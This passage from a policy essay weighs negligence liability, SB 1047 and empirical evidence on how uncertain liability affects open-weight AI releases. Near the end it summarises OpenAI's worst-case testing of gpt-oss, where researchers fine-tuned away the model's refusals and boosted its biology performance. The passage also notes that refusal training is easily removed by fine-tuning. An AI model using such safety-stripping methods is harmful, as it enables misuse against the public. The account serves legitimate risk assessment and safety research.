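| Weights for vetted users | 22.5 | 8 | 14.5 | 20% | 20.9 | 21.5 |
| Open weights | 25.5 | 10 | 15.5 | 50% | 20.5 | 23.5 |

Publishing the weights is best for society. But under full damages, the developer expects to pay $5 million (half of $10 million) if it publishes and only $1.6 million if it shares the weights with vetted users. So it chooses vetted access, which leaves society $1 million worse off than publishing would.

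Incremental damages depend on what the court would have permitted instead. Suppose the most open access that a court would accept is open weights with a chance of 50%, vetted access with 30%, hosting with 10% and no release at all with 10%. These chances produce the findings of carelessness in the table. A developer that publishes then pays $2 million on average if the court would have accepted vetted access, $4 million if it would have accepted only hosting, and $10 million if it would have accepted nothing. Its expected payment is

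0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = $2 million

The same calculation for vetted access gives $1 million. Publishing now leaves the developer with $23.5 million, while vetted access leaves it with $21.5 million, so the developer publishes.

Vagueness never stops a risk-neutral developer from making a worthwhile release if it receives the whole benefit and can only publish or withhold. In the example, it may still choose too little openness when there is a middle option, because vetted access cuts its chance of liability from 50% to 20%. The gap between full and incremental damages is wider when all courts are strict. If every court would accept hosting and nothing more open, the developer hosts the model under full damages, but under incremental damages it publishes and expects to pay $4 million.

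When open weights are more dangerous, incremental damages can instead allow releases that are worse for society than vetted access. With the other figures unchanged, publishing is better for society than vetted access if the expected harm of open weights is below $11 million. The developer publishes if that harm is below $9.2 million under full damages, or below $14 million under incremental damages. Full damages therefore prevent releases that would be better for society when the expected harm is between $9.2 million and $11 million, while incremental damages allow releases that should have gone only to vetted users when it is between $11 million and $14 million.

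The result also depends on the developer's share of the benefits. If it receives only a fifth, it hosts the model under full damages and chooses vetted access under incremental damages. It publishes under incremental damages only if it receives more than a third. A risk-averse developer may also hold back because a court that would not have permitted any release could still make it pay for a whole disaster.

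### What courts do

Grady and Kahan both argued that negligence law does not make careless defendants pay for all the harm that occurs, because a claimant must normally show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. An Ohio court illustrated this in 1918. If the people in charge of a 10-foot levee carelessly fail to raise it to 16 feet, they are not liable for a flood that would have overwhelmed a 26-foot levee. Ben-Shahar's (1997) survey of the economics of causation, *Causation and Forseeability*, accepts that the common law limits liability in this way and concludes that this greatly weakens the incentive to take excessive care.

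Grady did not think courts apply the incremental rule exactly. On his account, the claimant must name an omitted precaution that would have prevented the accident, but that precaution can go beyond the efficient level. Suppose a dam should be 120 feet high and its owner builds it to 110. Raising the wall from 110 to almost 130 feet may still be worthwhile as a whole, because the large gains from the first ten feet outweigh the losses on the next ten. After a flood that only a wall of at least 125 feet would have held, the victim gets nothing under incremental damages, but the owner has to pay under Grady's rule. If holding the flood would have taken 135 feet, the owner would have to pay only under full damages.

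Grady's best evidence is a California case, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970). A man and his son drowned in a motel pool. A statute required pool managers to provide a lifeguard or post a sign saying there was none. The motel argued that the only question was whether a sign would have saved them, since a sign would have satisfied the law. The California Supreme Court rejected this argument and let the claim rest on the missing lifeguard. Grady knew of no other case in which a defendant had tried the argument.

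A court that took this approach to model weights would let the claimant choose which alternative to compare with open release. Suppose the expected harm of open weights is $12 million, so that vetted access would have been best. Vetted access would have given up $3 million of benefits and avoided $4 million of harm. Hosting would have given up $5.5 million of benefits and avoided $6 million of harm, so the claimant could also fault the developer for not hosting the model. The developer would expect to pay $4 million under incremental damages, $6 million under Grady's rule and $12 million under full damages.

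Grady calculated that his rule penalises errors of the same size equally, whether a developer takes too much care or too little, so a developer unsure of the efficient level has no reason to lean either way. But he assumed that developers make mistakes and courts do not, reasoning that a lawsuit gives both sides far more incentive to gather information than anyone had before the accident. That assumption fits dams better than AI models, because a court may know little more than the developer did about how many attacks hosting the model would have stopped.

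### When courts cannot separate the extra harm

A court can tell how high a ball flew much more easily than it can tell whether a speeding driver would have hit the same pedestrian at a lawful speed. Schwartz suggests that courts follow the incremental approach where they can identify the extra harm, and that where they cannot, they often ignore the question and award full damages. Calfee and Craswell made a similar distinction in defending their own assumption. They thought the common law sometimes imposes full damages when care changes only the probability of an accident.

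Some questions about what caused a disaster involving open weights would be easy to answer. If the developer failed to filter biological data out of training and the model then helped with a cyberattack, the missing filter did not cause the harm. Most questions would be harder. An investigator would struggle to determine whether another month of testing would have found the weakness that mattered, or whether a host would have noticed the attacker and closed the account if the weights had not been released.

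Uncertainty of this kind need not lead to full damages, because the claimant has to prove causation. In the three-degree example, hosting would prevent 4 in every 10 of the disasters that open weights would cause. A claimant who knows nothing more about the attack cannot show that hosting would more likely than not have prevented it, so they recover nothing, and the next claimant fails in the same way. Ben-Shahar calls this the problem of "recurring misses". If hosting would have prevented 6 in 10, each claimant would win, and the developer would pay for all ten disasters, including the four that hosting would not have stopped. A small change in the evidence can therefore move a developer from no liability to full damages.

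One solution is to make the developer pay in proportion to the probability that its release caused the harm. If that probability were 40%, the developer would pay 40% of the damages after every such disaster, which on average equals the damages for the harm the release added. American courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about the drug DES, the court made each manufacturer liable for a share of every victim's harm in proportion to its market share. No court has extended this to AI models.

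Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability Under the Negligence Rule*, argues that the usual causation test can be impossible to satisfy and so fails to discourage carelessness. He would have courts ask instead whether the harm would have happened if the careless party had not engaged in the activity at all, for example if a speeding driver had not been driving. Suppose a $1 million precaution would prevent $4 million of a release's $10 million of expected harm. A developer that might escape liability for carelessness would take the precaution only if its chance of having to pay were above 25% under the usual test, or above 10% under Shavell's.

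In his model a careful party never has to pay, so the broader test cannot stop a good release. It could if courts made mistakes, because a developer wrongly found careless would owe damages for nearly all the harm its published weights made possible. Developers would then again have an incentive to take too much care. The critics' concern about vague duties is therefore strongest where courts both misjudge care and fail to make the comparison with permitted conduct. Nobody knows how often that happens, and Schwartz draws no confident conclusion about which approach is more common.

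### Misuse by other people

If a stranger misuses a model, the developer is liable for omitting a precaution only if that precaution would have stopped the stranger. In *Nussbaum v. Lacopo* (1970), a golfer's ball struck a man who lived beside the course, and the golfer had not shouted a warning. The New York court denied the claim partly because a person who heard such shouts all day would have ignored this one. Refusal training for an open-weight model can also be ineffective, since a little fine-tuning can remove it. A court could accept that a developer should have trained its model to refuse and still find that the omission did not cause the harm, because a capable attacker would have undone the training.

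The claimant would then have to name a precaution that the attacker could not have undone, such as keeping the weights private. Naming such a precaution makes causation easier to prove but carelessness harder to prove. In the original three-degree example, hosting the model would avoid $4 million of expected harm but give up $5.5 million of benefits, so a court that counted both correctly would not find the developer careless for publishing the weights.

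Negligence law also limits liability for remote consequences through the doctrine of proximate cause, and another person's wrongdoing can be a strong reason to apply that limit. In *McDowall v. Great Western Railway* (1903), boys broke into a railway wagon in England and sent it rolling downhill into the claimant. The railway had locked the wagon, braked it and coupled it to others, but a jury blamed it for not leaving the wagon behind a catchpoint, a safety device on the track. The Court of Appeal reversed the verdict, and Grady reads the decision as based on causation, not on whether the railway was careless. An open-weight developer could argue that criminals who strip out its safeguards resemble the boys. The argument is weaker if the developer's own tests had revealed the risk of that misuse before release.

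### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other models and public information. Under the but-for test, the releaser would not have to pay for harm that an attacker would have caused without the published weights.

This can reverse the developer's decision. Suppose some attacks would go ahead with other tools if the model did not exist, and courts exclude their harm from otherwise full damages. If these attacks account for $5 million of the expected harm at every degree of access, the developer gains $23 million by publishing and $21.9 million from vetted access, so it publishes. In this example, any figure above about $1.3 million leads to the same choice. The exclusion does not change which option is better for society, because the same $5 million of harm happens in both cases.

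The argument becomes less attractive when many developers can use it. If two companies publish equally dangerous models, each can say after an attack that the criminals would have used the other's. Courts already make an exception when two wrongdoers' acts would each have been enough to cause the harm. If two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, both are liable, although neither fire was necessary. That exception does not clearly apply here, because the attacker used only one of the models. If courts accept the argument without limit, the first company to publish a dangerous model bears some risk of liability, and each later company bears less than the one before.

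### SB 1047's exclusions

The definition of critical harm in the final text of SB 1047 adopted part of this reasoning. It excluded harm from information that a model outputs if an ordinary person could reasonably get the information elsewhere. It excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the software's ability to cause the harm. It also excluded harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The developer's duties referred to critical harm, so these exclusions narrowed both what the developer had to prevent and what it might have to pay for.

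The bill worked as a partial incremental rule. It compared the harm with what could have happened without the developer's model, but not with what would have happened if the developer had hosted the model or given access only to vetted users. The bill gave no formula for damages, so a court would have had to decide whether an open-weight developer was liable for $10 million or $4 million of expected harm in the example.

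The exclusion for public information was also narrower than the ordinary idea of marginal risk. It covered information, not a model's ability to carry out an attack itself. Calvin gives the example of a model that assembles obscure virology papers into instructions for a bioweapon, which would still count as a critical harm because an ordinary person could not do the same. In the text that AGORA reproduces, the alternative source also had to be "other than a covered model or covered model derivative". A developer could therefore point to a textbook or a small model below the thresholds, but not to a rival's equally powerful open weights. It could still have argued separately that its own model had not "materially enabled" the harm.

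The bill did not define "materially enabled." Calvin explains that a developer would not be responsible if a criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch and access to the developer's model had not helped. That is an easy case, and few criminals could train such a model themselves. He does not say whether the developer would be responsible if the model cut a year of preparation to a month, or raised the chance of success from 10% to 15%. Under a strict but-for test, the model in the second case would have caused only one in three successful attacks, which would normally be too few to prove causation. A court that read "materially enabled" as requiring a substantial contribution could hold the developer liable for all the successful attacks.

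Liability would be even harder to assign for attacks that combine several tools. Ben-Shahar describes two fires that separately have a 10% and a 20% chance of destroying a field, but together have a 50% chance. Economists have not agreed on a formula for dividing the extra 20 percentage points. If an attack combined an open-weight model with another company's hacking software, SB 1047 would have required a court to decide whether the model's contribution was material, but the bill did not specify how to treat the extra risk from combining them.

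## Evidence on how people respond to uncertain liability

In theory, a vague duty can make a developer take more care, take less, or withhold its weights, depending on quantities that nobody has measured for AI. Researchers have studied how people respond to liability in other fields, mainly medicine, but most observed what happens when liability grows or shrinks. The critics' second premise is about liability that is hard to predict, so it matters whether a study varied the amount of liability or its predictability.

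### Suppliers who left the implant market

A company that sells a general-purpose material has little control over what its customers make from it, much like an open-weight developer. Galasso and Luo (2019) studied such companies in the United States in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* In the 1970s and 1980s, large chemical firms such as DuPont supplied the polymers for pacemakers, heart valves and other implants. These suppliers told implant makers to rely on their own judgment about safety, and legal doctrine generally protected a supplier whose material was not itself defective.

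In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after surgeons found its implants breaking up inside patients. Patients then filed 651 lawsuits against DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and could afford to pay. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost it over $40 million, or about $61,000 a lawsuit. Each implant contained five cents' worth of DuPont's polymer, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

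DuPont stopped selling to makers of permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after patients with silicone breast implants began suing silicone suppliers. In a survey for the device industry's trade association, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, citing fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded that buyers agree to cover their legal losses and prove they had the insurance or assets to do it.

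Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Suppose the most that implant makers would pay for the material in one device is spread evenly between $0 and $100. A supplier with no competitors and no production costs charges $50 and sells to half of them. If each sale also brings $40 of expected legal costs, it charges $70 and sells to 30%. Once the legal cost reaches $100, no price can cover it, and the supplier leaves. This cost includes damages, lawyers' fees, managers' time and whatever the supplier would pay to avoid the uncertainty. A developer that lets people download its weights for free cannot offset legal costs by raising the price.

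To measure the effect on innovation, Galasso and Luo compared US patents for implants with US patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the failures had occurred, to isolate the effect of losing suppliers. The two groups followed similar trends before 1990. Afterwards, implant patents fell 36% below the level implied by the trend in other devices, and the gap widened as more suppliers left. In the same kind of comparison, applications to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval of high-risk implants fell by about half.

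Other explanations fit the data less well. American firms' implant patents fell relative to those of foreign firms, which could more easily buy from suppliers outside the United States. A loss of patient confidence in implants would have hurt both groups. Hospital records for 32 procedures also showed no significant drop in demand for implants. Some firms may have moved their research from implants to other devices, but Galasso and Luo estimate that such shifts account for at most 17% of the measured effect.

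The decline affected companies of every size and both important and minor inventions, as measured by how often later patents cited them. Suppliers could not easily tell safe implants from dangerous ones, so they stopped supplying the makers of both. The suppliers' own polymer research did not decline, even at DuPont, because implants were a tiny part of their business. Implant makers and patients bore the loss, which Galasso and Luo estimate at $4.1 billion a year or more, although this rough figure does not fully count the injuries that having fewer devices may have prevented.

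In this market, the evidence supports two of the critics' premises. Suppliers who could not make the final product safer protected themselves by withdrawing, and at least some of the lost products were valuable. The evidence on vagueness is much weaker. The legal standard for suppliers did not change in 1990. Suppliers had sold to implant makers for about 30 years under the same doctrines, and they withdrew after patients filed hundreds of lawsuits against one of them. The lawsuits raised both the expected cost of supplying implant makers and the uncertainty about that cost, and Galasso and Luo do not separate the two.

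### The 1998 law that protected suppliers

In 1998 Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act to bring the suppliers back. A supplier could ask a court to dismiss it from a case early if it had taken no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. DuPont had already won all its trials, so the law's main benefit to a supplier like it was quick, predictable dismissal. Over the next 18 years, suppliers invoked the law five times and won each time.

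This is the closest the implant case comes to a reduction in vagueness, and innovation did recover. Within four or five years, implant patents by American firms had returned to their earlier level relative to other devices. They did not rise above that level, which suggests that the missing inventions were permanently lost rather than postponed. However, Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive. The difference before and after the law was statistically significant only at the 10% level, and implant makers had also spent those years finding new materials and offering suppliers better contracts and insurance.

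The comparison with AI is imperfect too. DuPont made an ordinary polymer and had no part in designing the implants. An AI developer designs and tests the model whose abilities could cause the harm, so a court could reasonably expect more of it. A developer also has more options short of withdrawal than DuPont did, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data. But it has more reason to be cautious at the start, because it cannot take back published weights, whereas DuPont could stop selling when the lawsuits began.

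### When liability encourages innovation

Higher liability does not always reduce innovation, and Galasso and Luo describe two large studies that linked it to more. In 1993, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that large American firms that spent more on liability insurance also did more research and development. In 2017, Galasso and Luo found that medical-device patents fell in states that reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. Their explanation is that fear of lawsuits makes doctors want safer equipment, which manufacturers then invent. Both studies looked at differences in the amount of liability, not in how vague the legal standard was.

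If AI developers reacted in the same way, liability might encourage them to invent safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Galasso and Luo expect the harmful result when a rich supplier can easily abandon a risky market, its many small customers would go bankrupt if sued, and harms are hard to predict. They say such concerns may arise in AI. An open-weight release by a large technology company meets all three conditions fairly well, although a developer whose reputation depends on its open models would find that business harder to abandon.

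Galasso and Luo's later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026), examines how device manufacturers respond when patients sue them. Companies facing lawsuits introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same type of device, but the study found no such decline in other types of device and no slowdown in patenting. The implant withdrawals had wider effects because many kinds of implant depended on the same few suppliers. Many AI products likewise depend on a few open-weight models, so the implant case is probably the better guide to what would happen if their developers stopped publishing. The 2026 study compared different levels of exposure to lawsuits, so it does not isolate the effect of vague liability standards.

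### Doctors who fear lawsuits

Most research on liability and caution concerns doctors. They sometimes practice defensive medicine, ordering tests and treatments that bring patients little benefit and mainly protect the doctor from a lawsuit. According to *The Effects of Liability Rules on Medical Practice* (Kessler 1999), the malpractice system compensates only one in 15 patients injured by negligence, and five-sixths of the cases it compensates show no evidence of negligence.

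Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, used the records of elderly Americans treated in hospital for serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. In states that limited malpractice liability directly, for example by capping damages, hospital spending on these patients fell by 5% to 9% compared with other states, with no substantial difference in deaths or complications. Kessler reports that the extra treatment resulting from liability cost over $500,000 for each additional patient who survived a year.

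By the Hand formula, these doctors were taking too much care, since their precautions cost a lot and prevented little harm. But a cap on damages makes a lawsuit less expensive without making the standard of care clearer, so the study cannot show how much of the excess care came from vagueness.

People seem to respond to the burden of defending a lawsuit as well as to the damages. Malpractice insurance covers most of what a doctor has to pay, and premiums depend only weakly on the doctor's own record, so the remaining burden is mostly time and distress. Kessler and McClellan later estimated that reducing the burden of legal defence by a quarter would reduce the intensity of treatment by about 6%. DuPont spent $40 million on a legal defence that succeeded. A developer confident of winning in court might still hesitate to release weights if it expected a decade of hearings.

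Doctors also have an unusual reason to be cautious, because patients' health insurance pays for most of the tests they order and extra caution costs the doctor little. Developers pay for their own safety testing, so they have less reason to do too much of it. But when a developer withholds weights, the public can lose far more than the developer does, much as an unnecessary scan costs the insurer more than the doctor.

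### Military hospitals without malpractice suits

*Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) uses a natural experiment in the US military to study what happens when patients cannot sue their doctors for malpractice. Active-duty personnel cannot sue if military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their family members can sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber used these differences to separate the effect of liability from other differences between hospitals. They also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent many active-duty patients to hospitals they could sue.

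*Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018), published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, summarizes a study by Frakes and Gruber of military health records covering nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. Inpatient spending was about 5% lower when patients could not sue, and they received 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients' health suffered, and they describe the evidence for the 5% figure as suggestive. The effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely than others to be on a salary and active-duty personnel are healthier than the general population.

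This study compared some liability with none, so it too did not vary the clarity of the standard. It does suggest a limit on how much vagueness matters in these hospitals, because immunity removes the doubt about the standard along with the damages and lawsuits. Vagueness can explain no more than the 5% difference in spending, unless a perfectly clear standard would have made doctors do even less than they did under immunity.

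An open-weight developer could react more strongly than that. A doctor who is worried about a patient can order another scan and continue treatment. Hospital spending data capture that response well, but they capture much less about doctors who respond by turning patients away. The studies of doctors are therefore evidence about overcompliance, the critics' second premise, and the implant study is better evidence about overdeterrence.

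### Doctors whose standard changed

Other studies examined changes in the legal standard for doctors. Many American states used to judge a doctor by the customs of local doctors, then adopted a national standard. The change mattered because medical practice varies a great deal between regions. Frakes (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, compared surgery rates by county and found that local rates moved towards the national rate after states adopted the national standard. The effect was stronger in rural counties.

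The older rule also required a patient to find a local doctor willing to testify against a colleague, as Frakes describes in an appendix to *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*. Abolishing that requirement may have made it easier to sue, so part of the effect could come from a greater threat of lawsuits. But a general increase in lawsuits would not obviously push local rates towards the national average.

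Frakes and Jena suggest that damages reforms have only limited effects because courts hold doctors largely to the customs of their profession. They think changing the standard itself may change medical practice more. This is somewhat at odds with Kessler and McClellan's estimate of 5% to 9%, although that estimate comes from elderly heart patients in the 1980s and may not apply to other patients.

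The move to a national standard changed which practices the law treated as normal, but did not necessarily make the standard more or less vague. The doctors' response supports the prediction that care rises or falls with the standard, and it is a reason to take the comparison factor in SB 1047 seriously. If AI developers behaved like these doctors, open-weight developers would gradually adopt the practices of the companies that courts compared them with. In 2024, those practices included keeping the weights of the most powerful models private.

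### Experiments on unclear law

Yuval Feldman and Doron Teichman tested vagueness more directly. Economists usually treat a given chance of punishment the same way, whatever the source of the uncertainty. Suppose one rule clearly prohibits an act, but officials catch only half the people who do it. Under a second rule, officials always notice the act, but there is only a 50% chance that a court will decide the rule applies. If both rules carry the same fine, the expected fine is also the same, and a person who cares only about money should respond to both rules the same way.

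Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States versions of a hypothetical story. The expected penalty was the same in every version, but the source of the uncertainty varied. The students were less likely to comply when the content of the law was unclear than when the law was clear but its enforcement was uncertain.

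This contradicts the critics' second premise. Unlike the studies of doctors and suppliers, the experiment varied the source of the uncertainty while holding the expected penalty constant. People may feel less guilty about breaking a rule that might not apply to them. They may also more easily persuade themselves that what they want to do is legal, as Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci warned in their work on uncertain standards.

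The result does not transfer easily to companies. A student answering questions about a story has no lawyer or shareholders and risks nothing by answering. The experiment also compared two kinds of uncertainty, so it does not show what people do when an unclear law replaces a clear, fully enforced one. Finally, it measured willingness to comply, but a developer deciding whether to publish weights can also keep them private, which complies with the law however a court later interprets it.

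In a related experiment, Feldman and Lifshitz (2011), in *Behind the Veil of Legal Uncertainty*, asked a representative panel of Israelis how they would hire workers. The law gave benefits to people who did not count as employers. Uncertain benefits had less influence on participants' own choices than certain ones, and uncertainty mattered less to people who already had a strong preference. The experiment varied legal certainty, but it concerned a legal advantage, not a threat. If threats work the same way, a company firmly committed to open release would pay less attention to an unclear duty than a company with no strong view.

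Participants did expect uncertain benefits to influence other people. They may have overestimated how much others respond to uncertain law, or been unwilling to admit how much they respond themselves. This is a reason to be careful when predicting what Meta's lawyers would do, because that is also a judgment about other people's behaviour. Feldman and Lifshitz also cite tax law scholars who argue that uncertainty deters people more because they dislike risk, so scholars disagree about the direction of the effect.

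### Predictions about SB 1047

SB 1047 never took effect, so no company had to decide whether to publish weights under it. In July 2024, Understanding AI discussed an earlier draft of the bill and expected lawyers to advise caution. It also warned that the market could split into powerful proprietary models and much weaker open ones, which would hurt startups that could not afford to train their own models. The author thought the bill might have little effect, however, if companies learned to build better models for less than $100 million.

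Most of the other predictions came from people and firms with something at stake, such as Andreessen Horowitz and Brooks. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, since it sells access to models it hosts. Senator Wiener, the bill's author, told a sceptical audience in July 2024 that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. The implant suppliers had interests too, but they gave up sales when they withdrew, so their conduct is better evidence than a letter to a legislator.

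Yet Meta itself published Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, while ordinary negligence law was in force. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, gave commercial reasons. He said Meta had saved billions of dollars by publishing its server and data-centre designs, which suppliers adopted as standards, and he expected similar benefits from open models. A company that expects benefits on that scale will accept considerable legal risk. The model was below the bill's threshold, however, so its release does not show what Meta would have done with a model the bill covered.

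### Meta's decision in Europe

In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the European Union, saying that European regulation was unpredictable. Its main concern was how regulators would apply the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to models it wanted to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. It continued to offer its text-only models in the EU.

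Meta's decision to withhold its multimodal models from the EU comes closer to testing the effect of vagueness than anything else it did, because the United Kingdom had kept almost the same privacy law after leaving the EU. Meta planned to release the models in the UK and said it did not face the same uncertainty there. If that is true, Meta treated similar legal texts differently because it found one regulator easier to predict. The decision also gives some support to the critics' third premise, since Meta's precaution was to withhold the models from a large market.

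But the evidence comes from one company that was arguing with European regulators and had an interest in showing that uncertainty does harm. The EU is also a much larger market than the United Kingdom, with more regulators and potentially larger penalties, so the risks differed in size as well as clarity. A privacy regulator can investigate as soon as a product appears, whereas liability for a catastrophe depends on a rare event that may never happen. Companies probably respond more strongly to a dispute they expect soon.

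When Meta published multimodal models in September 2024, its licence excluded people and companies based in the EU. The licence may have protected Meta in a dispute with European regulators, but people in Europe could still get the weights from elsewhere. It would also have done little for a company worried that criminals would use its models to cause a disaster, since they would ignore the licence.

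### Release decisions since 2025

Developers have published many strong models since the veto of SB 1047. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 whose developer claimed that it rivalled leading proprietary systems, and the Qwen3.5 family of February 2026, which included smaller models with official instructions for running them on users' own hardware. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in 2025. None of these developers faced the bill's duty of reasonable care. The releases are consistent with the critics' prediction that developers publish when no such duty exists, but they do not show that the duty would have stopped them.

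Meta's policy has become more restrictive over the same period. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns. In 2026 Meta replaced Llama with the Muse models. It kept the weights of the first, Muse Spark, private, but later published those of another, Muse Glimmer. SB 1047 cannot explain this change, since it never became law.

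Commercial reasons could explain the decision to withhold weights. Competition from other hosts of an open model matters much more to a company that wants to sell access than to one that doesn't. Suppose a company expects to earn $500 million from hosting a model, and publishing the weights would cost it $200 million of that income but bring $50 million of benefits from outside developers. Publishing would leave it $150 million worse off, so it would withhold the weights even if it were immune from lawsuits. Understanding AI raised a similar possibility in 2024, that training might become too expensive for even Zuckerberg to give the resulting models away.

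Security is also a plausible cause, and it is harder to separate from liability. A more capable model can do more damage if criminals misuse it, which gives a responsible company a reason to withhold it and also raises the company's expected damages under ordinary negligence law. Meta could therefore have become more cautious partly because of legal risk, even though the law had not changed. Its public explanation mentioned safety, but a company that wanted to protect its revenue or avoid lawsuits would have good reason to give the same explanation.

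Gomes argues that restricting open weights in one country pushes developers and users towards less supervised alternatives elsewhere. His evidence comes mainly from export controls on AI chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025. Smuggling in violation of a clear ban is weak evidence of how companies respond to an unclear duty of care. However, the releases by DeepSeek and Alibaba, which develops Qwen, show that capable open models can come from developers who face little risk from California courts.

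Data that would isolate the effect of vagueness are hard to collect. Galasso and Luo could count patents, but a company that decides not to publish a model's weights may never disclose that it considered doing so. A survey would have the same weakness as the one on tax guidance, because a company can complain about unclear law without giving anything up. Release dates and licence terms are more reliable because they record what companies did. Researchers could compare how one company releases the same model in places with similar laws but different amounts of official guidance. Meta's plans for the EU and the United Kingdom offered such a comparison in 2024.

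## Capability thresholds as a clear rule for release

If uncertainty about what courts will require leads some developers to keep their weights private, a legislature could replace the duty of reasonable care with a bright-line rule. A developer would check its model against a set threshold before publishing the weights, and no jury would later have to decide how careful the developer should have been. The threshold could be based on the computing used in training, the money the developer spent, or the finished model's performance in tests.

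### What the line measures and what it decides

A developer can work out a model's training computation and cost before training starts, but neither figure measures danger. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) looked at the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. They treat size as a rough proxy, since much larger models are often more capable. Newsom's message vetoing SB 1047 was harsher about using computation and cost to judge danger.

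Proxies such as training compute and cost can miss a capable model, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shows. According to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so the run used at most about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. At $3 per chip-hour, it cost about $6 million, against a threshold of $100 million. The bill would not have covered the model, but after OpenAI fine-tuned it for biology, it performed about as well as o3, one of the company's most capable hosted models, on a group of outside biosecurity tests.

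A capability threshold is meant to measure the danger itself. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "High" level for biology when it gives inexperienced people meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats.

A capability threshold can trigger duties or decide whether the developer may publish. SB 1047's compute threshold only triggered duties, and a separate ban on unreasonable risk governed release. Company policies mostly work by triggers too. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes them as if-then commitments. If a model crosses a lower threshold, the company might offer it only to verified users, and if it crosses a higher one, the company might not release it publicly at all, as Anthropic decided with its Mythos model because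 of its hacking abilities.

A capability threshold that only adds duties for a hosted model largely works as a ban on publishing the weights of an open one, even if it wasn't written as a ban. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025 and still offered it to customers, with safeguards on its own servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't enforce those safeguards or check who uses the model.

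### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) described the tests behind the gpt-oss release in unusual detail. They tested for biological weapons and cyberattack risks. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's policy, because the model was far from the High threshold there and they doubted that a little fine-tuning would change this.

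They also had to decide which attacker to worry about, and chose a skilled team with good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Zhang thinks developers too often leave these assumptions unstated, and proposes that they specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before testing. These assumptions matter a great deal for a threshold, because an attacker with $200 will get less out of the same weights than one with $1 million.

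The researchers then modified the model as this attacker might. They trained it to answer requests it had learned to refuse, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

One biology test asks long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the experts. Developers of earlier open-weight models had often estimated the risk of a release by how often the model refused unsafe requests, and gpt-oss would have looked harmless by that measure.

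The hacking results hardly changed. The model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. In the simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided.

Comparing these results with the "High" threshold took judgement, because the threshold is a description with no set score. OpenAI used the performance of human experts as a guide. On a test of errors in laboratory procedures, every model scored below 36.4%, the cutoff for the top fifth of experts. On a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers seldom write down, every model beat the equivalent cutoff of 63%, but none matched the 80% that experts scored when their most common answer to each question was counted. Whether the models passed the second test therefore depends on which expert benchmark the tester uses.

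OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with models attackers could already download, since a release adds little risk if similar models are freely available. On most of the biology tests, at least one of DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned those three models for harm, so the comparison probably overstated the relative danger of gpt-oss.

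OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, and the company published the model. Outside experts had reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. The company still chose which hazards to test for, ran most of the tests and made the final decision about a product it wanted to release. Wallace and colleagues say that the tests were only one part of that decision, alongside threat models and the available safeguards.

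### Other companies' lines

Nobody could repeat this exercise for Meta's models of the same year. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released its most advanced open-weight series without any public assessment against its published safety framework, which does not commit the company to publishing one. They found no common standard for deciding when to release weights, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

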